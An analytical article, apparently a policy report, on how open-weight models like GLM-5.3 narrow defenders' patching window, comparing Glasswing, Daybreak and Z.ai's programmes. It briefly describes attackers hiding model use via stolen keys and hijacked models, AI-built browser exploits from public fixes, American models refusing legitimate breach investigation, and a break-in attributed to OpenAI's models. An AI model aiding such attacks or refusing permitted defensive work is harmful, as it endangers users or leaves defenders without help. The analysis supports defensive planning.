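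When someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no provider sees the requests. A victim can still notice the break-in, and Google finds that current attack tools leave plenty of traces. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin therefore slightly overstated the problem when he told Axios that an attacker could work this way "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". But the traces on a victim's network may not show which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

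| Attack | Model | How investigators learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 30 organisations, September 2025 | Claude | Anthropic detected misuse of its model |
| WordPress sites, spring 2026 | Claude | Anthropic detected misuse of its model |
| Planned mass attack, reported in May 2026 | Unknown | Google analysed the exploit |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | Dream found the agents' files in an online archive |
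| Failed autonomous attacks on internet-facing servers, reported in August 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | The attacker's agent left a file server exposed |
| French websites, reported in November 2026 | Several, some local | The attacker left a server exposed |

Without a provider's records, investigators often depend on attackers' mistakes. Trend Micro's account of the Mexican attacks also draws on leaked conversations. The public record therefore probably overrepresents careless attackers, as well as attacks that used closed models. An intelligence service with its own hardware and good security would be among the least likely attackers to appear in it.

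Some attackers use other people's hardware and accounts. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a tool that looks for other people's unprotected models and uses them to plan and carry out attacks. The security company Symantec learned of it only because the operators sent their instructions to a decoy. Stolen keys also make closed models harder to monitor. The activist who attacked the WordPress sites ran the campaign for a month on stolen Claude keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

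### How much does the missing case prove?

Suppose attackers have carried out N successful attacks with downloaded models, and investigators have a chance q of exposing each one and identifying the model. If the cases are independent, the chance that the public has heard of none is:

chance of no known case = (1 − q)^N

If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming a known case (an invented figure), there would be a 36% chance of no known case after 20 attacks, and less than a 1% chance after 100. If each attack had only a 1% chance, there would still be a 37% chance of no known case after 100 attacks. The lack of a known case is therefore some evidence against very widespread use by careless criminals, but almost none against occasional use by skilled ones.

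There has also been little time for reports of attacks using GLM-5.3 to appear. Its weights had been public for 84 days when Help Net Security reported Google's findings on 17 November. Anthropic published its 2025 case about two months after detecting it, and Dream's findings appeared more than a month after the attack on Taiwan. Investigators could already know of a September or October attack that used GLM-5.3 but not have published it yet.

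Attackers may also be slow to use the models' full abilities. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that many AI-made exploits found in the wild were poor, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. In October, hundreds of supposed exploits for two PHP flaws appeared online but did not work. A model's success in a well-designed test is therefore a poor guide to what an average criminal will achieve with it, though a few skilled users would be enough to cause serious harm.

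Attackers can hide which models they use more easily than they can hide the effects of their attacks. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws. GLM-5.3 can't have caused much of it, because its weights came out only six days before the end of the month. Counts from September onwards will be a better test, especially if investigators can separate a real increase in attacks from better detection.

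## Can defenders patch within the time the lag gives them?

The maker of a browser that updates itself can probably find a flaw, fix it and deliver the fix within four months. A hospital with specialised equipment probably can't get a fix installed even within seven. Four to seven months is the usual estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking, and AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. But defenders can't spend all of it patching, because they first need access to the closed model and then have to find the flaws. The preparation window is what remains of the lag after all the necessary work:

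preparation window = lag − (access + finding + confirming + reporting + fixing + installing)

All the terms are in days. If the result is positive, the machine is patched before attackers can download a model as good as the one that found the flaw. If it is negative, attackers have that many days to look for the same flaw while the machine is still vulnerable. They may not succeed, because they have to pick the right program, find the flaw and write an exploit.

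The formula describes one flaw on one machine. Large products have hundreds of flaws, and an attacker may need only one that the maker fixes late.

### Access and finding

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, who could use Mythos Preview immediately. About 150 more organisations joined on 2 June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). They had waited 56 days, almost half of a four-month lag.

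Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that after one month most of the project's partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws (rated high or critical), and that the total exceeded 10,000. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

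Anthropic has not said how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners have fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), calling the data "fishy" and objecting to having to take the company's word for it.

The total may also include flaws that are less serious than they first appeared. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 as serious, or 62% of those checked. The same correction would reduce the partners' total to about 6,200, but Anthropic doesn't say how far the partners had already checked their own findings. Mozilla's 271 flaws are better evidence than the total because Mozilla fixed them and released the result.

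### Confirming

Raw results can need a lot of checking. In CyberGym, the Berkeley benchmark, models accidentally caused 759 crashes, which led to 9 confirmed zero-days, or one for every 84 crashes. Software did most of the sorting, so people had to analyse about four crashes per zero-day.

The ratio was better when Wang and colleagues asked models to search for new flaws. GPT-5 produced 2.5 crashes for each zero-day and GPT-4.1 produced 2.3. Both models were from 2025 and looked only for memory errors, so other kinds of flaw would probably need more checking.

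False alarms are a smaller problem with the newest models. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidate flaws that Claude models had reported in open-source code and judged 6,009 (94%) to be real. But Anthropic had 37,966 candidates by then, and about five in six had not been independently reviewed.

The backlog is growing. The firms had reviewed 198 reports by April, so they have since managed about 30 a day. Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates between 8 September and 2 November, about 215 a day. It had also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, which leaves about 28,000 in the queue. At 30 a day, the firms would need more than two and a half years to clear the queue, even with no new findings. They review the flaws that look most serious first, so a dangerous flaw should wait much less than that, though one that the model underrated could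 wait a very long time.

### Reporting and fixing

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, because it presumably includes only flaws that already have a patch. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The other 455 will raise the average if they take longer.

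By November, 12% of all reported flaws had been patched, slightly below the 14% of serious flaws patched as of May, although many of the reports were less than two months old. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

A project with one flaw can manage a two-week fix, but Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each. If a small team of volunteers fixed that many one after another at two weeks each, the last patch would be ready after 15 weeks, which is most of a four-month lag.

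Companies that own their code can patch faster because they don't have to report the flaws to anyone else. Anthropic says customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Most were presumably easier than those Mythos Preview finds, but the comparison suggests that much of the delay in open-source projects comes from coordination and a shortage of people.

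#### A dispute about the number of fixes

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, calls Glasswing's record a "staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, 15 more than on 8 September.

The true number of fixes is probably much higher than 217. Garrity traced 442 public vulnerability records to Anthropic's work, and makers usually publish such a record together with a patch. Anthropic's dashboard, which counts patches separately, shows 629 fixes, though even that is a small number after seven months. Garrity notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so the increase of 15 may reflect the timing of its updates more than the maintainers' progress.

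Garrity has stronger evidence on duplicates. The ledger had 2 in September and more than 1,650 in November, when they made up over a fifth of its entries. He thinks that when findings wait too long, someone else finds and fixes the same flaws. Some of the duplicates could also be flaws that Anthropic recorded twice. If he is right, users benefit from the earlier fixes, but other people, possibly including attackers, can find many of these flaws.

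#### Who does the checking now?

In October, Anthropic launched a free scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their code and check the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* quotes Anthropic explaining that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The scanner reduces Anthropic's backlog by shifting validation to maintainers, who were already short of time.

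Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, had received 45 reports by 6 November. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could track, he had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet judged nine. He had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 he had judged, compared with the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed as real.

The two rates measure different things. The outside firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer won't fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. No person had checked the scanner's reports before Stenberg saw them, and curl is unusually well audited. But a maintainer has to read a report before rejecting it, so every rejected report delays the fix for a real flaw.

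### Installing

Nobody has published how long users take to install the patches from Glasswing. Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not mean users have widely installed them.

Browsers are easy to patch because Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week and install most of them automatically. Companies that manage their own servers usually test a patch first, then install it during a scheduled maintenance period. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told Help Net Security that the coming updates would arrive "faster than your change windows were built to handle". The number of patches had already grown by May, when the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual.

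Hospitals, power stations and factories face the longest delays. The programming blog jyn.dev points out that someone may have to visit the machine in person, or update a system in stages so that it never stops completely. A new Linux patch doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said patching is "really, really difficult" for operators of critical infrastructure.

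The WannaCry attack gives a rough idea of the delay. Microsoft released the patch for the Windows flaw on 14 March 2017, and the attack began 59 days later, on 12 May. Many organisations, including hospitals in England, still hadn't installed the patch. It was an ordinary Windows update, which should be much easier to install than new software for a medical device.

### Two examples in days

A browser maker that joins Glasswing on the first day and finds a flaw in its own code can write the patch itself. A maker of hospital monitors that joins on 2 June starts later, and if it finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product, it has to wait for the component's maintainers to write the patch. It then has to build the patch into its own software and test it, and the hospital has to install the result.

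If the hospital can take the monitors out of use only twice a year, an update that becomes available at a random time waits 91 days on average. Several of the other figures are also assumptions, because nobody has published real ones.

| Stage | Browser | Hospital monitor | Where the figures come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaining access | 0 | 56 | Glasswing's April launch and June expansion |
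| Finding the flaw | 30 | 30 | Partners' results after a month |
| Confirming it | 7 | 30 | Assumption |
| Reporting it | 0 | 1 | Assumption |
| Fixing the code | 14 | 14 | Anthropic's average for serious flaws |
| Building the fix into the product | 0 | 60 | Assumption |
| Installing it | 14 | 91 | Weekly updates plus a week for users to restart; two maintenance periods a year |
| **Total** | **65** | **282** | |
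| Window with a four-month lag (122 days) | 57 | −160 | |
| Window with a seven-month lag (213 days) | 148 | −69 | |

The browser maker finishes about two months early even if the lag is only four months. It could take twice as long to confirm, fix and install and still finish in time. The hospital finishes more than five months late with the four-month lag and more than two months late with the longer one.

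Earlier access alone would not have let the hospital patch in time. If the equipment maker had joined Glasswing on the first day, the total would have fallen to 226 days, 13 days longer than a seven-month lag. If the hospital had also installed the update within 30 days instead of 91, it would have finished 48 days before a seven-month lag ended, but 43 days after a four-month lag ended.

The browser result is also an average, so some flaws take longer. If Mozilla had fixed 95% of its 271 flaws on schedule, 13 or 14 would still have been late. The window also excludes users who never restart their browser.

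A defender without access to the closed model starts on the same day as the attackers, when the open-weight model comes out. If that defender has to find its own flaws, its window is negative however long the lag is. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers, and it may be the first model of its kind that some defenders can use. Most organisations don't need to find flaws in other companies' products themselves, but they depend on somebody finding and fixing those flaws early enough.

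#### How long defenders actually had

In exploit writing, GLM-5.3 lagged Mythos Preview by 140 days. The browser maker in the example would have finished patching 75 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and the hospital 142 days after. Open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by 2 November, 69 days after the weights came out.

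Attackers may not be able to find all the others, though. The reports are still secret, so attackers would have to search for the same flaws themselves, and GLM-5.3 is less proven at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

Defenders who relied on Anthropic's forecast would have planned for more time than they got. On 2 June, the company said it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 84 days later, less than half of the six-month minimum. The forecast could still come true, since it was about many developers and GLM-5.3 is one model. But defenders' time to prepare ends when the first model without effective safeguards is released, so that date is more useful for planning.

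### Publishing a patch starts a second clock

A published patch shows attackers where the vulnerability is, usually in a few changed lines, so they only have to write an exploit before users install the patch.

exposure = time from publishing the fix to installing it − time to write the exploit

The danger comes earlier for open-source software, because developers often add the fix to the public code before they send users an update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit that delay. They gave it only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. The model built a web page that a visitor only had to open for it to read files on their computer and send them to the attacker, who might also be able to steal saved passwords.

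It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and no provider, including Z.ai, blocked it.

A real attacker would have to spend more at first, since Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic copy of the browser's environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. That fix should make similar attacks harder.

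Weekly updates don't fully solve this. Suppose a fix appears in the public code at a random time during the week before the update. If the exploit takes two days to build, attackers will have it before the update in five cases out of seven, and in those cases they will have an average of 2.5 days to use it. If it takes 12 hours, they will have it in 13 cases out of 14, with an average of just over three days to use it. A fix that first spends weeks in a test version gives them longer. Daily updates would arrive before the two-day exploit was ready, but would leave users less protected against a faulty patch.

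Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes out of public code until they are ready to send, and releasing them faster. They also advise against fixing flaws together if an attacker could combine them. Hiding source code protects makers of closed software less than it used to. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from the finished Windows program, but Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

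#### An exploit for $20.40

A model needs less skill to help attackers exploit a flaw once the flaw is public. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit for a computer with an ARM64 processor. According to Kumari, this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

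GLM-5.3 had failed against Chrome in the Epoch AI experiment, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on computing. The results are compatible because the tasks were very different. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attack the current version of Chrome, using fixes that users hadn't received yet, whereas Anthropic gave the smaller model two flaws that were already known. Chrome users who have installed the patch for either flaw should be safe from this exploit, since it needs both.

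Someone at Hacktron, a security company, had done similar work with Claude Opus earlier in the year. That work cost $2,283 and took a week, including about 20 hours of human help. The Flash exploit cost less than a hundredth as much and needed about a sixtieth of the human time. Only part of the saving comes from better models, because the exploits were different and Anthropic's staff may have been better at guiding the model.

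Hacktron's target was Discord, a chat program that contains its own copy of Chrome. That copy was nine major versions out of date, or about eight months behind on Chrome's four-week release schedule at the time. Users who had updated their browser still had the old copy in Discord. The table's favourable result for browsers therefore doesn't extend to the many programs that contain one.

The hospital is worse off. In the example, the maintainers publish their patch on day 131 and the hospital installs it on day 282, so attackers can study the fix for 151 days. With a four-month lag, attackers already have the open-weight model when the patch appears. Even if they take two days to write the exploit, the monitors remain exposed for 149 days. With a seven-month lag, the monitors would be exposed for about 67 days. That figure may be too low, because a weaker model than the one that found the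 flaw may be enough to exploit it once the patch is public.

If the maintainers publish the patch at once, everyone who can update quickly is safe, but the hospital's risk goes up. If they wait for the hospital, everyone else stays vulnerable for another five months, and somebody may find the flaw in the meantime. For widely used software, publishing early is usually better because far more people can update than can't. The maintainers could help the hospital by warning the equipment maker privately, so that the two patches could come out closer together.

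### Who gains in the long run?

Anthropic thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage. Developers can scan new code before releasing it, while attackers normally have to wait until it is public. A fix also protects everyone who installs it, so defenders need to find each flaw only once. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said it hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders" (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*).

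Firefox is the best evidence for this view. Mozilla, which owns the code, writes the patches and controls the updates, removed 271 flaws in a single version. If software makers scanned every change this way, far fewer new flaws should reach users.

VulnCheck's figures are also consistent with defenders patching in time. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws he traced to Anthropic, and he argues that this undermines the company's warnings about danger. But attackers never use most published flaws, and users may have patched many of these before anyone had an exploit. If early access worked as Anthropic intended, few of the flaws would appear in attacks. We therefore can't tell from this count whether the flaws were never dangerous or defenders fixed them in time.

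The main argument against lasting safety is that each better model finds flaws that earlier ones missed, as also happened with Firefox. Mozilla searched the browser with Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview then found more than ten times as many flaws. Months later, Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 and an unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's defences. Some of these flaws may have been in new code, but a clean scan doesn't mean that a program is free of flaws. The zero-days in the CyberGym study had been in the programs for at least 969 days on average, although Google continually runs automated tests on such projects.

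Whether defenders keep up depends on how soon the next model arrives. Suppose attackers get a significantly better open-weight model every six months, or 183 days. The browser maker needs 65 days to find, fix and deliver a patch, so it can finish one round before the next begins. The hospital needs 282 days, so it would still be waiting for patches from the first round when the second began, and its backlog would grow with each new model. A programmer writing on jyn.dev thinks Z.ai will probably have a model as good as GPT-6 Astra by autumn 2027. This is one person's extrapolation from past lags, but it is in line with the official measurements.

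So both sides may be right about different machines. Software that its makers scan before release and update automatically will probably become much harder to attack. Old equipment will probably become easier to attack, partly because patches for newer software reveal flaws in older versions. Ji considers it an open question how much Glasswing will help organisations with few resources, which often have the oldest systems.

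There is not yet enough evidence to say which effect is larger. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the overall balance, though their experiment favoured the attacker. Repeated scans of the same code would support Anthropic's hope if today's best models found fewer serious flaws each time and later, better models added only a few more. Anthropic's rising total of 37,966 candidates can't show whether this is happening, because the company may also have been scanning additional projects.

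### What national cyber agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their own defence, and AISI says its measurements of the lag reinforce that advice. Basic security here includes protections that work even when a patch is late. Anthropic's May update points to the controls recommended by the British centre and by NIST, the American standards agency:

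- changing insecure default settings on the network;
- requiring a second proof of identity at login;
- keeping detailed logs, so that staff can notice a break-in and respond.

These recommendations are old, but they matter more for the hospital than for the browser maker. Working a little faster won't get the hospital's monitors patched in time, so the hospital has to assume that attackers may have an exploit while the monitors are still vulnerable. It can make the monitors hard to reach from the rest of the network and watch for unusual activity around them. A second login check would stop many attackers who have only a stolen password, but it would not stop an exploit that bypasses the login.

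A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, similarly argues that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should concentrate on making public and private systems harder to attack. It also agrees with the Five Eyes cyber agencies that the technology is already beyond anyone's control. Better security would be worth having even if the technology could still be controlled, because most recorded attacks used stolen passwords or flaws that already had a patch.

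## How do restricted-access programmes choose whom to protect?

A developer that runs a restricted-access programme chooses which defenders get a head start in searching for flaws, and the rest start on the same day as the attackers. Anthropic picks a small number of organisations whose software many people depend on. OpenAI takes applications from anyone who does defensive work, and keeps its most capable hacking models for the organisations it has checked most closely. Z.ai held back its model's weights for eleven days before publishing them, and offers free security checks to open-source projects.

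### Project Glasswing

Glasswing started in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic announced about 150 more in June, and each had to meet its security requirements before getting access to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners are alike in that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. The company estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group also added organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with few members in the first group.

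The new members come from more than 15 countries, which Anthropic's announcement does not name. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. 9to5Mac's *Project Glasswing is growing ahead of Mythos-class model releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says Samsung and NATO reportedly joined.

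Members use the model to search their own code, write patches and check new software before release. They can also use it to simulate attacks on their systems, or to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent most memory errors. They have exchanged information and working methods, but the announcement does not require them to. It also gives no end date for the programme.

### Daybreak

OpenAI introduced the two tiers of its programme in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's general models for work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red, for people who research flaws or test defences by attacking them, adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for hacking.

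Red access allows far more than Blue access. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as building an exploit from several flaws or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. A defender with Blue access can therefore find a flaw and test a patch, but will rarely get the model to build an exploit that proves how dangerous the flaw is.

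Under OpenAI's terms, adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is open only to organisations. The strongest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI checks identities and monitors use, and since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key. Applicants must describe their organisation and the work they plan to do, but the terms don't require them to report the flaws they find to anyone.

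The terms list no eligible countries either. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and with European Union bodies including its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. All six countries are also on Free Press Journal's list for Glasswing. American public bodies get easier terms, since OpenAI approves every verified government entity for Blue at half the normal price.

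### Open Source Shield and OpenVuln

Z.ai announced Open Source Shield together with GLM-5.3 in August. Baptista and Chen report that the company would audit selected open-source projects, provide the model for defensive work and add code checks to ZCode, its programming product. According to Inc. Russia, the audits are free, and open-source developers also get a free allowance of model use. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a related service, OpenVuln, which uses GLM-5.3 to scan codebases for flaws.

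Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that Z.ai's approach looked like a Chinese Glasswing that "sees openness as an asset rather than a drawback". The comparison is fair for the audits, where Z.ai chooses the projects. But Glasswing's members can use a model that outsiders can't get, whereas anyone can now download GLM-5.3. That is also a problem for Z.ai's "trusted access" scheme, which is meant to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions.

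| | Glasswing | Daybreak | Z.ai's programmes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can join | Organisations Anthropic selects | Individuals (Blue) and organisations (Blue or Red) that OpenAI approves | Open-source projects; Z.ai selects those it audits |
| Known size | About 200 organisations, June | About 2,000 organisations and workspaces, September | No public count |
| Countries | More than 15, no official list | No list in the terms | No announced limit |
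| Permitted work | Defensive work, mostly on members' own code | Systems members own or may test | Defensive work, but no control over the downloaded model |
| Duty to share flaws | None announced | None in the terms | None announced |
| When access widens | At Anthropic's discretion | Model by model | Weights public after 11 days |

The lack of a duty to share matters most for open-source code. A member company that finds a flaw in an open-source library can fix its own copy and tell no one, which leaves every other user exposed. Most members probably do report such flaws, since maintaining a private copy takes extra work, but the published rules don't require them to.

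### A few members or many?

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but it has admitted about 200. The June expansion added 150 organisations eight weeks after the launch. At that pace, reaching 100,000 would take about a century. Checking members one at a time can protect the most important software, but it can't reach everyone who needs protecting within a lag of four to seven months.

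The argument for a small programme is that every member has staff, contractors and passwords that an intruder could use. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in during a year (an invented figure), and that the risks are independent:

chance of at least one intrusion = 1 − 0.995^(number of members)

The chance of an intrusion is 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. At Daybreak's size an intrusion would be almost certain, so OpenAI has to limit what each account can do, on the assumption that attackers will gain access to some of them. This is a good reason for having two tiers.

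Outsiders have reportedly gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's June announcement doesn't mention an intrusion, but a company announcing an expansion has little reason to bring one up, so the omission doesn't settle whether the reports are true. If they are, the damage would depend on what the outsiders got. Anthropic can close a stolen account once it notices the misuse, but it could not recall stolen weights.

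A developer can also reach more people without admitting them to its programme. OpenAI lets security companies build its models into the products they sell, so customers benefit from the models without having direct access to them. More than 35 such products and services existed by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A small water company may get protection this way without applying for access, if it can afford the product.

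OpenAI has pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting in the United States. It gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. Much of the sum is access that OpenAI values at its own prices, so the pledge is less generous than it sounds. But it goes to the kind of organisation that Glasswing's first group mostly lacked.

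### Coverage against speed

A programme that admits more members usually takes longer to protect them. As an invented example, suppose a narrow programme covers 60% of critical code within three months and then stops, while a broad one covers 90% but needs eight months. Code is covered once makers have patched the flaws the restricted model can find and users have installed the patches. An open-weight model as good as the restricted one appears after five months.

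If the broad programme progresses steadily, its coverage on that day is:

90% × 5/8 ≈ 56%

At five months, when attackers get their model, the narrow programme is only four percentage points ahead. The broad one catches up about ten days later, at 8 × 60/90 ≈ 5.3 months, and finishes 30 points ahead. So with a five-month lag and steady progress, the broad programme is the better choice unless attackers can do most of their damage in those ten days.

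Steady progress is an optimistic assumption, though. If the broad programme spends its first months vetting members and all its patches arrive in the eighth month, attackers have three months in which all the code is exposed, compared with only 40% under the narrow programme.

| Lag | Narrow programme | Broad, steady progress | Broad, all patches in month eight | Narrow first, then wider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
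| 4 months | 60% | 45% | 0% | 66% |
| 5 months | 60% | 56% | 0% | 72% |
| 7 months | 60% | 79% | 0% | 84% |

The last column is for a programme that covers 60% by month three and then expands steadily to 90% by month eight. This programme does best at every lag in the table, and Glasswing's growth from 50 members to 200 roughly follows the same pattern. It also takes the most work, because the developer has to recruit new members while the first ones still need help with their patches.

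Real code varies in importance, so if a developer first admits the makers of the most important software, as Anthropic tries to, the first 60% may account for well over 60% of the risk. But the other 40% probably includes many hospitals and utilities, which have the most to lose from joining late because they take longest to install patches.

### Companies or open-source maintainers?

Open-source code makes up an estimated 70–90% of modern software, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page. When maintainers patch a common library, they protect everyone who updates, including the customers of companies that no programme has admitted, whereas a company's patch protects its own customers. Admitting maintainers is therefore a very good way to protect many people per member.

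Maintainers are also the members with the least time. OpenAI cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Glasswing gives maintainers free access, and the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues that the programme would be no use to them without it. But free access doesn't give volunteers more time to fix the hundreds of flaws that a model finds.

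OpenAI chooses projects to protect through Patch the Planet, a programme it founded with the security company Trail of Bits. Each selected project gets a security engineer for a week. The researchers agree priorities with the maintainers, remove false alarms and duplicates, and send patches along with their findings. By 1 November, 65 projects had joined, and the work had produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of the patches.

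That is about 24% of the findings, while Anthropic knew of patches for 12% of reported flaws at about the same time. OpenAI's total includes findings that nobody had confirmed yet, so its true repair rate could be higher. But the projects OpenAI worked with had volunteered, whereas Anthropic sent reports to 680 projects whether they had time or not. The result fits the idea that maintainers need labour more than bug reports, but it can't show how much of the difference was due to the engineers.

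Extending the help would not be very expensive. Spending one engineer-week on each of the 680 projects would take one engineer about 13 years, or a team of 52 about three months. Experienced security engineers are scarce, but this is a small effort compared with a $1 billion subsidy.

Z.ai's scans put less of a burden on the company because maintainers request them. The drawback for maintainers outside China is that Z.ai learns of the flaws at the same time they do, and on a strict reading of China's rules it would have to tell the industry ministry within two days. A maintainer who runs GLM-5.3 on rented or private hardware gets much the same search without that risk.

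### When American models declined to help

Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's models because leading American models declined to help, as Axios reports.

A model may refuse a request like this because reconstructing a break-in means reading the attacker's commands and working out what they did, which can look very much like preparing an attack to a filter. OpenAI conceded in August that its filters can also block legitimate defensive work. GLM-5.2 is less strict. CAISI found that its safeguards allow help with developing exploits, so the leniency that helped Hugging Face would also have helped an intruder.

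Daybreak Blue covers this kind of investigation, but it launched about a month after the break-in. An earlier version of OpenAI's vetted access existed at the time, but neither Axios nor Baptista and Chen report whether Hugging Face had applied for it. Applying during the break-in would probably have been too late, because OpenAI has to review the request, an administrator has to enable the access, and then each user has to switch it on.

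This points to a weakness in choosing members by the importance of their code. The organisation that most urgently needs a permissive model is the one under attack, and nobody can predict which one that will be. Developers could give emergency access to organisations under attack. OpenAI has done something similar for American water systems, offering free credits, Daybreak access and technical help after recent attacks on them. But such help depends on the developer's goodwill, and Hugging Face's need arose from OpenAI's own mistake.

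Hugging Face has an interest in telling this story because its business depends on open models. Z.ai, a Chinese company, also has an interest, and cited the case when it launched Open Source Shield. It argues that if a few organisations hold the strongest weapons, the best defences should be available to everyone. That is a reasonable complaint from any country whose defenders need an American company's approval. In June, an American government order suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so even approved members can lose a model they depend on.

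### Should access widen on a fixed date?

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Glasswing was meant to let defenders start on the most important systems before similar models became broadly available. This suggests widening access when a rival catches up, but it is hard to know when that has happened. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came 23 days after Z.ai published the weights, and Anthropic's own comparison came 12 days later. A developer that waited for either result would have left everyone outside its programme several weeks behind the attackers.

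A rival's announcement would be a quicker signal, but Z.ai gave only eleven days' notice. A rule tied to rivals also gives a developer that wants to sell its best model a reason to exaggerate how close those rivals are.

A fixed date is easier to plan around. A hospital supplier that knew it would get the model on 1 July could hire people and book maintenance periods for the summer. But if an equally capable rival model came out before then, attackers would have it while the supplier was still waiting. If the rival came out later than expected, the developer would have widened access sooner than it needed to, giving criminals more accounts to steal.

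Anthropic did not openly use either rule. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access to a model like Mythos. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to everyone. Nobody outside the company could have planned for this release, although it came well before GLM-5.3.

OpenAI treats each model separately instead of setting a single date. At the end of November, Blue members had looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and older general models, while GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards unless the organisation had Red access. If OpenAI moves models down a tier as stronger ones arrive, most defenders will always be somewhat behind the best model, but the models they can use will improve. OpenAI does, however, want organisations to use its $1 billion subsidy within six months of September, which is about as long as the higher estimates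 of the lag.

### Shared software crosses the boundary

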